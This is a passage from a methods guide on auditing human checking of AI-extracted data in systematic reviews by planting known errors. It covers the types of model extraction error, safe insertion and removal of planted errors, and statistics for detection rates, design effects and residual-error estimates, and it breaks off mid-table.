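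The industry figure may understate how well the verifiers did. All three skilled coders agreed on only 86% of the industry codes, and where they split two to one, a verifier who sided with the minority could be counted as wrong. The figures also give the net reduction in errors, so any correct code that a verifier made wrong would cancel out one that the verifier fixed. But Lyberg reports that Statistics Sweden often assumed, as a rule of thumb, that dependent verification leaves 50% of errors in place. More recently, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, reported that control coders missed at least half of the errors.

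Lyberg concluded that the better clerks should do the first coding and the weaker ones should verify it, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Suppose one group of clerks gets 20% of codes wrong and another gets 10% wrong, and that verifiers from either group catch half of the errors they see. If the better clerks verify, 10% of codes remain wrong. If they do the first coding, only 5% do. Swedish evaluations suggested that the share of errors caught was fairly stable, but managers resisted Lyberg's idea.

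The same arithmetic is a reason to use a good AI model for the first extraction. If the model makes half as many errors as a person and the check catches the same share of them, half as many will remain in the table. But a better model may mostly make errors that are hard to see, in which case the check would catch a smaller share.

Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* reports similar results for American health records. Earlier studies at the National Center for Health Statistics, the US agency that compiles data on births, deaths and illness, and at the Census Bureau had found that verifiers who could see the first code accepted up to 70% of wrong codes in some cases. They almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one. This method, called dependent verification, worked better for simple items such as age and sex than for medical coding, which needs long training.

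Harris also shows how bad batches can pass quality control when verifiers miss errors. Under one plan, a verifier checked a sample of 90 records, and the agency accepted the batch if the verifier found no more than seven errors. A batch with 14% of its codes wrong would pass about 5% of the time if the verifier caught every error, and about 71% of the time if the verifier missed half of them. A review team runs the same risk if it checks a sample of a model's values and trusts the rest because the checker found few mistakes.

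The agency therefore had two or three people code the same medical records without seeing each other's answers. In a study of death records, all three coders agreed about 90% of the time, and in those cases the code was right 98.5% of the time. When only two agreed, it was right slightly less than 80% of the time. So independent coding also leaves some errors, even though it costs more.

Researchers have also run experiments on whether people notice missing entries. Before some surveys, field workers walk through an area with an existing list of homes and update it. *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing* reports that the workers tended to leave the list as it was, without adding missing homes or deleting wrong ones. Lyberg and colleagues report that the workers still added 81% of the missing homes.

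That is encouraging for checking entries of "not reported". But a field worker who walks the whole street passes every home missing from the list, so the comparison holds only for checkers who read the whole report.

### What to expect from trained review staff

| Setting | Checkers | Type of error | Share of items wrong | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company emission tables | 2,784 online workers | Altered digits | 57% of scored values, all types together | 82% |
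| Company emission tables | Same workers | Wrong year or scope | As above | About 77% |
| Company emission tables | Same workers | Broke the reporting rules | As above | 31% |
| AI-drafted patient messages | 20 primary care physicians | Wrong or missing medical content | 22% | About 33% |
| Mammograms with suggested ratings | 27 radiologists | Wrong rating | 30% of the last 40 | 20% to 46%, by experience |
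| Manuscripts sent for peer review | 418 to 522 reviewers per paper | Major flaws in trial reports | Nine major flaws in each paper | 29% to 33% |
| Swedish census, household relationship | Census verifiers | Real coding errors | About 1.6% | 53% |
| Swedish census, industry | Census verifiers | Real coding errors | 14.6% | 34% |

The studies count different things as "detection", which is one reason an average of the last column would be meaningless. Some online workers only had to mark a value as wrong, while others also had to type a replacement. The physicians had to remove the error from the draft, the radiologists had to give the right rating, and the peer reviewers had to decide that a flaw was worth writing about. The census figures are net reductions in error.

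Any average would also depend on which errors the researchers chose to plant. The same online workers would have caught about 77% of the errors if nine in ten had been altered digits and the rest had broken the reporting rules, but about 36% if the proportions had been reversed.

People may also search less carefully when errors are rare, as research on airport baggage screening suggests, and most of these experiments had a far higher error rate than a good model does. The Swedish verifiers did better on the item with fewer errors, but that item was also much easier, so the census figures don't show how much each factor affected the result.

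Trained review staff have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They know the difference between a standard error and a standard deviation, so the 31% for rule-breaking values is probably too low for them. Unlike the radiologists and physicians, they also have a report in which most values have one definite answer. But they have to search long documents for hundreds of values, most of which will be right.

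Evidence from systematic reviews suggests a similar range. If the earlier studies that Gartlehner summarised are comparable, their error rates imply that verifiers removed between 30% and 55% of the first extractor's errors. Those verifiers were checking other people's work, and a language model's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

Until it has its own results, a team could reasonably assume that its checkers will catch about half of all errors. They will probably catch more of the altered digits and fewer of the errors that require thinking about what a number means. A claim that they catch 90% would need direct evidence. If a model gets 40 of 1,000 values wrong, catching 50% of the errors leaves 20 in the table, while catching 90% leaves four.

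## Choosing, inserting and removing planted errors

People catch some kinds of error far more often than others, so the planted errors should resemble the ones the team's own model makes, in roughly the same proportions. The auditor must remove every planted error before anyone uses the table.

### The errors that models make

Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent count in *EviStreams*. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on studies from completed medical and dental reviews. For 52 of the studies, they classified all 1,003 mismatches between the extracted values and the reviews' own data, and an expert in review methods verified every label. Only 298 were model errors. The right-hand column below shows how an auditor could plant each type of error if the model had extracted the insomnia trial correctly.

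| Model error | Share of the 298 | A planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole row missing | 25% | Delete the row for a later follow-up |
| "Not reported" when the value is in the paper | 21% | Replace the two hospital admissions with "not reported" |
| Wrong arm, table or time point | 20% | Enter the pre-treatment mean as the 12-week mean |
| Wrong group of people, or the next column | 16% | Enter the 106 people assigned as the number analysed |
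| Wrong denominator or wrong part of the document | 12% | Give the admissions as 2 of 212 people instead of 2 of 106 |
| Treatments mixed up | 5% | Describe the leaflet group as having used the app |

These shares describe the mix of errors, not how often models make them, because the researchers mostly picked studies with low-scoring fields. Nearly half of the errors were omissions. Most of the others attached real information to the wrong thing. Tan and D'Souza (2026) explain the failures they found in the same way in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*. The models they tested could recognise individual items but swapped their roles or tied numbers to the wrong analysis. According to *meta-pipe* (2026), a paper on an automated review system, a common version of this mistake is confusing the results for everyone assigned to a treatment with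 the results for those who followed it as planned.

Older and smaller models left out more. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested three models available in April 2025. Missing fields made up 88% of all errors and incorrect values 10%. One incorrect value gave a control group 32 people instead of 17. Invented values were uncommon even in models from 2024. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) attributed 91% of errors to missing or incorrect data. An auditor should therefore plant few numbers that appear nowhere in the report.

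Many entries are correct but incomplete. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) graded 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee surgery. GPT-5.2 got 31 fields partly right and 25 wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro got 37 partly right and 21 wrong. A typical partial entry had the correct mean but no range. The grading was strict, and a count without its percentage also lost marks. A team should therefore decide in advance whether such gaps count as errors in its own table.

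None of these studies gives a separate rate for standard errors entered as standard deviations. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, a Cochrane tutorial (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025), calls this one of the most common data-entry errors in reviews, but it is about reviews in general, not AI extraction. A few of these errors are still worth planting because they can have a large effect on the pooled result. The auditor should report them separately, since nobody knows what share of the planted errors they should make up.

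Different tools also make different mistakes. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (2025), ChatGPT and the research assistant Elicit shared only one identical error. Seven of the ten errors that only ChatGPT made came from running text, while four of the six that only Elicit made came from tables. Errors depend on the set-up as well as the model. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted a cancer trial's subgroup results in a single pass, 8 of the 12 rows contained an error and 2 were missing. A system of several agents built on the same model got everything right.

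Published counts are therefore only a starting point. A team can get its own counts by carefully re-extracting a sample of recent reports and sorting the model's errors by type. It should repeat this whenever the model or prompt changes.

Reviewers who learned the job by checking other people's work may be used to a different mix of errors. In *Frequency and Type of Errors in Data Extraction Within Systematic Literature Reviews*, Rice, Roussi and colleagues (2024) analysed the checking sheets for 96,675 human-extracted data points. Checkers found missed data in 8.2% of them, incorrect values in 2.3% and correct values in the wrong column in 0.5%. But the sheets record only the errors that checkers noticed, and misplaced numbers are easy to overlook.

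### Saved errors and altered values

An auditor can reuse real model errors, with their original formatting and source links, if the team has kept the model's raw output from earlier reviews. EviStreams, for instance, already keeps this history by storing the AI's value, each reviewer's value and the final decision together.

The most serious drawback of using saved errors is that an archive of corrections contains only the errors that somebody caught. If checkers usually notice a wrong mean but miss a wrong sample size, the archive will fill up with wrong means, and an audit based on it will make the checkers look better than they are. Re-extracting a sample of reports avoids this problem but takes much more work.

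A saved error is also tied to one report, so to reuse it unchanged, the team has to send that report through checking again, and someone who corrected the error last year may remember it. Saved errors from a 2024 model may also be a poor guide to the mistakes of its replacement.

The auditor can instead start from a correct value and alter it. This takes a few minutes per error, works with any report, and gives the auditor control over the mix of errors, but it is hard to make the result believable. If the auditor types a random number, a text search will show that it isn't in the report, whereas a model's wrong number often does appear there. Neighbouring values can also reveal an alteration. Suppose 94 of 106 participants were analysed, and the auditor changes 94 to 106 but leaves "89% analysed" in the next column. A checker who divides 106 by 106 will get 100% and find the error without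 opening the report.

Checkers may also learn an auditor's habits. If every planted mean comes from the row above, they will start looking one row up. Having two people devise the planted errors helps. Before the audit, they can mix these errors with real ones and ask an experienced reviewer from outside the team to tell them apart. If the reviewer does much better than chance, the planted errors need revising.

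For most teams, the best compromise is to copy the types and proportions of real errors but create the individual wrong values by altering correct ones. Replacing 94 with 106, for example, follows a pattern that researchers have seen in real AI output, and the auditor can apply it to any trial that lost participants.

Running the model again on the current reports may also produce some real errors that no checker has seen. When Oami and colleagues repeated their extractions, the models' answers for outcome data agreed across three sessions only 45% to 66% of the time. Newer models may be more consistent, but a rerun costs little. Vivekanantha and colleagues paid $3.22 to run two models over all eight of their studies.

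### How much damage each error would do

The auditor should grade each planted error by its effect on the pooled result, because missing an error that changes the review's conclusion is more worrying than missing a trivial one. This requires recalculating the result with the error in place.

Suppose the insomnia trial analysed 96 people in the leaflet group, with a mean score of 12.8, and 94 in the app group, with a mean of 9.8. Both groups had a standard deviation of 5.8. The app group's scores were therefore 3.0 points better, and the variance of that difference is 5.8²/94 + 5.8²/96, or about 0.71. Suppose also that the other trials in the review together show a benefit of 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.5, which is a variance of 0.25.

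A simple meta-analysis weights each result by one divided by its variance. The insomnia trial gets a weight of 1.41 and the other trials get 4, so the pooled benefit is

(1.41 × 3.0 + 4 × 1.0) / (1.41 + 4) = 1.5 points.

The table shows what happens to that figure if a checker misses one error in the app group's data. The grades follow a rule that a team could set in advance. An error is minor if the pooled result stays the same to one decimal place, major if it changes, and critical if the comparison treatment now looks better.

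| Error that the checker misses | Pooled benefit of the app | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 points | |
| 106 people instead of 94 | 1.5 points | Minor |
| Standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 5.8 | 1.8 points | Major |
| Mean "not reported", so the trial drops out | 1.0 point | Major |
| Pre-treatment mean of 17.5 instead of 9.8 | −0.5 points | Critical |

A report that prints standard errors for one group usually prints them for both, and a model that misreads one will probably misread the other. If 0.6 were entered for both groups, the insomnia trial would outweigh all the others and the pooled benefit would be 2.9 points. An auditor imitating this mistake should change both values and count them as one planted error.

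An error's grade depends on the specific error and the review it appears in. Oami and colleagues class any wrong number of patients as a major error, but recording 106 instead of 94 makes almost no difference here. The same error would matter more in a trial that lost half its participants. The team won't have final results at the time of the audit, so the auditor can approximate them with the previous version of the review or the model's unchecked values.

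Some serious errors barely change the pooled result. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that extracted deaths from SELECT2, a trial of a procedure for removing blood clots. The review needed deaths within 90 days, which were 68 of 177 people with the procedure and 71 of 171 without it. The agent instead entered deaths in hospital, which were 42 of 178 and 44 of 174. The table then had 86 deaths instead of 139, but the ratio of the two death rates is 0.93 either way. The trial would get about half its proper weight, but the pooled figure might still change little. Similarly, omitting a side effect would not change the insomnia result. The auditor should be able to raise an error's grade when it would give readers a false fact about deaths or harms.

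### Two benchmarks with planted errors

In November 2026 two research papers described planting errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers. This meant solving many of the same design problems that arise in seeded-error audits, although neither paper involved people checking extracted data.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was useless because the models found the errors too easily. Litvak made subtler ones by deleting text as well as changing it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 of the 100. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions.

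An audit that contains only wrong numbers would probably be too easy, and a small trial run is a good way to find out. To plant omissions, the auditor should delete entries from the extraction table and leave the study report unchanged, so that a checker can find the missing values in the original. Litvak's systems saw only the altered paper, so they had to guess that something was missing.

Making errors harder to spot until people start to miss them makes sense in a benchmark but is a mistake in an audit. Litvak wanted to compare systems, and a test that everyone passes can't do that. A review team wants to know how many of its model's errors its checkers miss. If most of the model's errors are easy to spot, most of the planted ones should be too. Litvak chose errors evenly across categories and acknowledges that nobody knows how closely they match the errors in real papers. He also did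 not verify all 100 by hand. A review team needs to do this, because it will score its own staff against the answers.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used a more controlled design with 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. They made four versions of each paper. One was clean, and the other three usually had four errors each: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind. Each type of error appeared once as subtle, once as clear and once as blatant across the three altered versions. One subtle error changed a count of galaxies from 47,279 to 47,269, and one blatant error changed 14 galaxies to 140.

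Spreading the errors out kept each version closer to a normal paper. The researchers also checked whether a blatant error distracts reviewers from a subtle one nearby, and found no measurable effect. They did not test whether the mere presence of other errors matters, because they lacked the resources for versions with a single error. Human checkers may become suspicious after finding one mistake, so a limit of one or two planted errors per report seems sensible.

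The clean copies let the researchers measure how often a system raised false flags. For most systems, under 10% of the flags on clean papers were false. This differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct values that are flagged. A review team also needs unaltered reports to measure false flags, and someone has to confirm the values in them, because a flag on an unaltered value may mark a real error.

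Their severity levels describe how visible an error is, which can differ from how much damage it does. Ten missing galaxies are hard to spot but matter little, while a standard error entered as a standard deviation can be both hard to spot and serious. An audit should record visibility and damage separately, because the most worrying errors are the damaging ones that checkers miss.

A program also tested every alteration before the researchers accepted it. The text to be changed had to occur exactly once, the new text had to be different, and the paper still had to compile. These tests catch clumsy edits with little effort, but they can't show that an alteration is believable, or even that it is an error. Some documents also lack the material for certain kinds of error. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for any mathematical errors. Similarly, in data extraction, if a report gives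 only standard deviations, there is no standard error to put in their place.

### From the first value to the last

The following steps assume that the team has settled what to tell its checkers and how many errors to plant.

1. Confirm each correct value twice. Two people find the value in the report separately, without seeing the model's answer, and the auditor uses only values on which they agree. Copying the answers from a published review is risky. In 27% of the mismatches that Kosuri and colleagues classified, the review's own entry was wrong, blank or falsely marked "not reported", even though two people had extracted every study. The auditor should also leave out values with two defensible readings, which accounted for another 11%. If the model's value is already wrong, it stays as it is and goes into a separate list of real errors, for someone to correct after the check.

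2. Choose places at random within each type of error. The auditor lists every place where the error could occur, such as every sample size in a trial that lost participants, and a random number generator picks from the list. People who choose by hand tend to favour prominent tables or clever traps. Some reports should get no planted errors at all.

3. Have someone outside the checking team insert the errors before the checkers open the table. A planted value needs the same number of decimals as its neighbours, the same wording for missing data, and a confidence score if the software shows one. Its source link should lead to a passage that contains the wrong number, so the link for 106 would go to the box for people assigned. A real error can have a working link too. In tests by Xie and colleagues, 96% of extracted numbers had one, but a working link doesn't guarantee that the passage supports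 the number. The edit must not appear in a version history that checkers can open. The person inserting the errors should also run the software's automatic range checks, because an error that those checks stop would never reach a checker.

4. Keep a locked record outside the project's shared folders. The auditor and one deputy should have access. Without a deputy, an illness or resignation could leave errors in the table that nobody else knows about.

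5. Block export while any planted value is live. The block has to cover downloads, analysis scripts, charts that refresh themselves and copies for co-authors. Xie and colleagues traced a real error along this route: an automated system entered 58 events where the correct number was 36, and the 58 went on into the statistics and the material for the manuscript. A planted value remains live until the auditor restores it, even if a checker has changed it, because the checker may have typed 49 instead of 94.

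6. Save the checkers' answers, then restore every value. This includes source links and deleted rows. The auditor also has to look at anything that someone calculated from a planted value. A checker who accepted 106 may have used it to work out the standard deviation and entered 6.2 instead of 5.8. Changing 106 back to 94 would leave the 6.2 in place.

7. Compare the final table with the record. A script confirms that every listed place now holds the correct value, and a second person confirms that the number of restored values equals the number planted. The script then compares the rest of the table with a snapshot from before the errors went in. Each difference should match a correction that someone logged and verified. This second comparison can reveal an error that the auditor inserted but forgot to record. Only then does the auditor lift the block.

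The record for one planted error could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Insomnia trial, app group, people analysed at 12 weeks |
| Correct value and its source | 94, last box of the flow diagram |
| Who confirmed it | Two names and dates |
| Model's original value | 94 |
| Planted value and its link | 106, box for people assigned |
| Type, damage and visibility | Wrong group of people; minor; subtle |
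| Who inserted it | Name, date and time |
| Checker's response | Accepted, flagged or changed, with any value typed |
| Values that depend on it | Standard deviation, if calculated from the standard error |
| Who restored it and who verified that | Two names and dates |

### The live table or a separate copy

Planting errors in the live table tests the check under normal conditions. It also adds little work for the checkers, who have to check that table anyway. But only the removal procedure keeps the errors out of the published review, and one missed step could leave an error in.

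A separate test table is much safer because nothing in it is used in the analysis. However, checkers have to do extra work that contributes nothing to the review, and they may be more careful than usual if they can tell that the table is a test. They may also remember the answers if the table contains reports they have already checked.

A third arrangement avoids most of these problems. The auditor keeps a master table that the checkers never open and gives them a working copy, with the planted errors, as the table to check. Afterwards the auditor transfers their corrections to the master, skipping the planted errors and any values that depend on them. If the auditor forgets a planted error that a checker accepted, it stays in the working copy.

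When errors are planted in a working copy of the master table, an error that someone forgets to remove doesn't end up in the review. It can still get there if someone replaces the master with the whole working copy, so the export block and the final comparison are still necessary. A small team can do this with two spreadsheets. Planting errors in the live table makes sense only if the software doesn't allow a second copy and can enforce the export block itself.

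### Forgotten errors in a living review

In an ordinary review, which ends with publication, a planted error left in the data affects one set of results. In a living review, the team reuses the same table at every update and usually does not recheck values that someone approved a year ago. A forgotten error can therefore pass through several updates while appearing to have been checked.

New trials may not do much to dilute a planted error left in the table. If the insomnia trial's standard errors stayed there, labelled as standard deviations for both groups, its weight would be about 132 instead of 1.4. It would take roughly 90 more trials of the same size and precision to match that weight.

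Planted errors can also return after the auditor has removed them. Backups from the week of the audit still contain them, as do any copies that colleagues made for other projects. If the team uses approved entries as examples in the model's instructions, a planted error could lead the model to make more of the same kind.

A living review should therefore use the working-copy arrangement whenever possible and plant errors only in newly added reports. The auditor should label or delete backups from the audit period and finish removing the errors before the update's analysis begins. The script from the last step takes seconds to run, so it can be repeated at every later update to find any error restored from an old backup. Someone has to keep the record current, because if a published correction to the trial report changes 94 to 93, the script will otherwise report the corrected value as an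 error.

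## How many errors to plant and how to calculate the results

Suppose a team plants 20 errors and its checkers catch 16, a detection rate of 80%. With a different 20 errors, the same checkers might easily have caught 14 or 18. The team needs to know how much chance could have affected the rate before acting on it.

### The interval around a detection rate

The usual answer is a 95% confidence interval. If an auditor could repeat the audit many times and work out an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true detection rate. The textbook formula is

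p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of planted errors that the checkers caught and n is the number planted. For 16 out of 20 it gives 62% to 98%.

This formula works badly for small audits. If checkers catch all 20 errors, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to 100%, which wrongly implies that they could never miss one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated AI test results with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

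They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 16 out of 20, the centre is (0.8 + 0.096)/1.192, or 75%, and the interval extends 17 points either side, from 58% to 92%. The centre is below 80% because the formula shifts results from small samples towards 50%. For 80 out of 100, the shift is smaller and the interval is 71% to 87%. The free Python library SciPy can calculate the interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes the same interval for AI test results with as few as three attempts.

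| Planted errors, 80% caught | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% |

Ten errors can reveal that a check has collapsed, but not much else. Beyond 100, each extra error buys little precision.

A score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with missing about one error in seven. If checkers miss a share m of errors, their chance of catching 20 in a row is (1 − m)²⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 14%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, because the team only cares how high the miss rate could be. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, here 15%, and *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) points out that the Wilson interval takes a similar form for perfect scores. To bring the bound below 5%, checkers would have to catch 59 out of 59 errors. A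 team that catches 98% of errors would do that only about 30% of the time.

Comparing two teams takes more errors than describing one. The number to plant for each team is roughly

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true detection rates. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and wanting an 80% chance (the test's power) of noticing one that is. For rates of 80% and 95% the formula gives 72, and a slightly more careful version gives 76, so about 75 errors per team is a reasonable plan. With 20 each, the audit would detect this large difference only about three times in ten. Telling 80% from 90% takes about 200 each.

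*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends doing this calculation before comparing AI models, and giving both models the same questions. Using the same test material works well for audits too. If two teams check separate copies of one table, both will tend to find the same planted errors hard to catch, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. With a correlation of 0.3 between the teams' results, the number of planted errors needed could fall from 75 to about 56.

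### Errors that share a checker or a report

All these formulas assume that each planted error is caught or missed independently of the others, which is often untrue. A checker who has never understood standard errors will miss every error that involves one, and a badly scanned PDF can hide all the errors in a report. If one tired person checks all 100 planted errors in an afternoon, the team learns mostly how that person performed that day and little about its checking in general.

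Statisticians handle this with a design effect, which for groups of equal size is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of planted errors in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. ρ is 0 if missing one error doesn't change the chance of missing another in the same group, and 1 if people catch either all the errors in a group or none. Dividing the total number planted by the design effect gives the number of independent errors that would be equally informative.

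Suppose five checkers get 20 planted errors each and the intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 100 errors give about as much precision as 34 independent ones. If the checkers catch 80, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 64% to 90% instead of 71% to 87%. Clustering within reports widens the interval less if each report contains only a couple of errors. With two planted errors in each of 50 reports, even a ρ of 0.3 gives a design effect of 1.3.

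The size of the correction is hard to guess in advance. Miller calculated it for AI reading tests in which several questions share a passage. On one test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. On another test, the standard error grew by 10%. Beck and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.25 when they planned their experiment with emission tables. They estimated it from earlier work by non-experts on similar data.

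However, in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's formula for grouped results still gave unreliable intervals for small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate worked throughout. A review team with a statistician should use a model like that. A team without one could plant only a few errors in each group, assume a design effect between 1.25 and 2, and state the assumption next to the result.

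Whether a shared checker matters also depends on what the team wants to know. If three people do all the checking and the team wants to know how well those three are doing now, the differences between them are part of what it is measuring, not sampling error, provided each gets a fair share of the planted errors. But if the team wants to predict how next year's recruits will do, it has a sample of only three people, however many errors it plants.

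### Estimating the errors that remain

A team can use the share of planted errors its checkers caught to estimate how many real errors they missed. The idea comes from software testing, which took it from wildlife biology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist tags some, puts them back and sees what share of a later catch has tags. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a technical report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with suggesting the same method for software, using bugs planted in a program.

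Suppose an auditor plants S errors and the checkers catch s of them, along with r real errors. The unknown is R, the number of real errors there were to begin with. If planted and real errors are equally easy to catch, the checkers should catch about the same share of each:

s/S = r/R, and therefore R = r × S/s.

If checkers catch 30 of 40 planted errors and 60 real ones, there were about 60 × 40/30 = 80 real errors, and about 20 are still in the table. The same calculation works with two people's independent lists of errors instead of planted ones, which suits teams that already extract everything twice.

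Chance can change the estimate a lot. In an example from the 1977 report, a program contains 80 real bugs and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 bugs. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the formula gives 80 real bugs. If 6 are planted it gives 63, and if 4 are planted it gives 105. The report also derives confidence limits, which work out at roughly 7 to 45 for the estimate of 20 remaining errors above. Publishing "20 errors remain" without that range makes the estimate look far more precise than it is.

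A bigger worry is the assumption that planted and real errors are equally easy to catch. The checkers found 60 real errors, but the number they missed depends on the share of real errors they catch, which nobody has measured.

| True detection rate for real errors | Real errors at the start | Still in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67 | 7 |
| 75%, the same as for planted errors | 80 | 20 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 |
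| 37.5%, half the rate for planted errors | 160 | 100 |

Software researchers have tested the assumption that planted errors are caught at the same rate as real ones, with mixed results. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, ran bug-finding programs on Wireshark, a tool for analysing network traffic. It had 49 known existing bugs, and they had planted 26 more. The eight programs that found anything caught an average of 29% of the planted bugs and 9% of the existing ones. The seeding formula would therefore have given an estimate of about 15 existing bugs instead of 49.

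The researchers attribute this partly to complexity. Ten of the 26 planted bugs were simple, compared with 6 of the 49 existing ones. The programs found planted and existing bugs at similar average rates in one class, errors in handling blocks of memory. Matching planted errors to real ones by type may therefore help, though it didn't make the rates similar in every class.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reported a more favorable result. The researchers made 408 versions of 17 Pascal programs, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran before failing. Planted and real errors were about equally hard to expose overall, but difficulty varied a great deal among errors of the same type. Occasionally a planted error corrected a real one, which an auditor can avoid by altering only values confirmed as correct.

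Neither experiment tested people comparing a table with a document. In extraction, planted errors are likely to be easier to catch because an auditor plants them where the model had the right answer, which tends to be in passages clear enough for a model to read. Real errors occur where the model made a mistake, and a table that is hard for a model to read may well be hard for the checker too. I would treat the seeding estimate as a likely minimum for the number of errors that remain, unless the team has its own evidence that its real errors are no harder to catch.

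### Weighting by error type

An overall detection rate depends on the mix of planted errors, as the emissions experiment illustrated. At its rates of 82% for altered digits, 77% for wrong cells and 31% for broken reporting rules, the same workers could score 76% in one audit and 50% in another:

| Mix of planted errors (digits / wrong cell / rules) | Calculation | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 0.8 × 82 + 0.1 × 77 + 0.1 × 31 | 76% |
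| 20% / 20% / 60% | 0.2 × 82 + 0.2 × 77 + 0.6 × 31 | 50% |

A team that ran the first audit in spring and the second in autumn would wrongly think its checkers had become much worse. To prevent this, the auditor should calculate the detection rate for each type of error separately, then average the rates, weighting each type by its share of the model's real errors. This is the same calculation as in the table, but it uses the real mix of errors instead of the planted mix.

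Weighting the results by error type means the auditor doesn't have to plant errors in realistic proportions. If only one real error in ten is a standard error entered as a standard deviation, a realistic set of 40 would contain four of them, too few to learn much about that type. The auditor can plant 20 instead and give that type a weight of 10% in the overall rate. The advantage of planting in the real proportions is that the simple overall rate is already correctly weighted. The 1977 report makes the same point about bugs that differ in difficulty.

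The real mix of errors has to come from a careful re-extraction, not from the checkers' corrections. Suppose the true mix is 20% altered digits, 20% wrong cells and 60% broken rules, and the checkers catch each type at the rates above. Their corrections will then be about 33% altered digits, 31% wrong cells and 37% broken rules. Weighting the detection rates by those shares gives an overall rate of 62%, when the true rate is 50%. If re-extraction isn't possible, the auditor can roughly undo the distortion by dividing the number of real errors caught in each type by that type's detection rate. This fails if checkers catch no planted errors of some type, because the number of real errors of that type is then unknown, and a spreadsheet can easily show it as zero.

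### Adding false alarms

A checker can raise the detection rate just by flagging more values. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, provides separate measures of how well a checker can tell right values from wrong ones and how willing they are to flag. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) note in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory applies wherever people must tell two kinds of thing apart.

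The theory assumes that every value gives the checker some amount of doubt. Wrong values cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct values look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The checker flags anything above a personal threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average doubt for wrong values and the average for right ones, in standard deviations:

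d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of zero means the checker does no better than chance.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 2% |
| d′ | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.1 | 0.84 + 2.05 = 2.9 |
| Errors missed, if 100 of 2,000 values are wrong | 10 | 20 |
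| Correct values flagged | 380 | 38 |

Ben is better at telling correct entries from wrong ones, but Ana flags more freely. If the model holds, Ben would catch about 98% of errors if he flagged as freely as Ana, and Ana would catch about 53% if she flagged as rarely as Ben.

That doesn't make Ben's check better, since Ana leaves half as many errors in the table. But her false alarms cause 380 unnecessary second looks, and a team that had to pay for them might do better to ask Ben to flag anything he has slight doubts about. Auditors should always report the detection rate and the false alarm rate alongside d′, because readers can't work out from d′ alone how many errors got through.

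The measure also rests on an assumption that may be false, namely that doubt varies equally for right and wrong values. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* found that d′ often fits baggage screening poorly. It recommends calculating an alternative, d_a, as well whenever one group has both more detections and more false alarms. With the suggested slope of 0.5, the formula is

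d_a = 1.26 × (z(detection rate) − 0.5 × z(false alarm rate)).

Ana then scores 2.2 and Ben 2.4. Ben is still ahead, but a gap that small could easily disappear with other assumptions or a few more errors. If the two measures rank two people differently, the team shouldn't claim that either person discriminates better.

A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite. The common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (caught errors, missed errors, false alarms and correct acceptances) before calculating the rates. For example, catching 20 out of 20 errors becomes 20.5 out of 21.

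### What counts as a catch

None of this arithmetic helps if two people would score the same response differently. The auditor needs written rules before the audit starts. In the insomnia trial, the correct number of people analysed is 94 and the planted value is 106:

| The checker's response | Detection | Correction |
|---|---|---|
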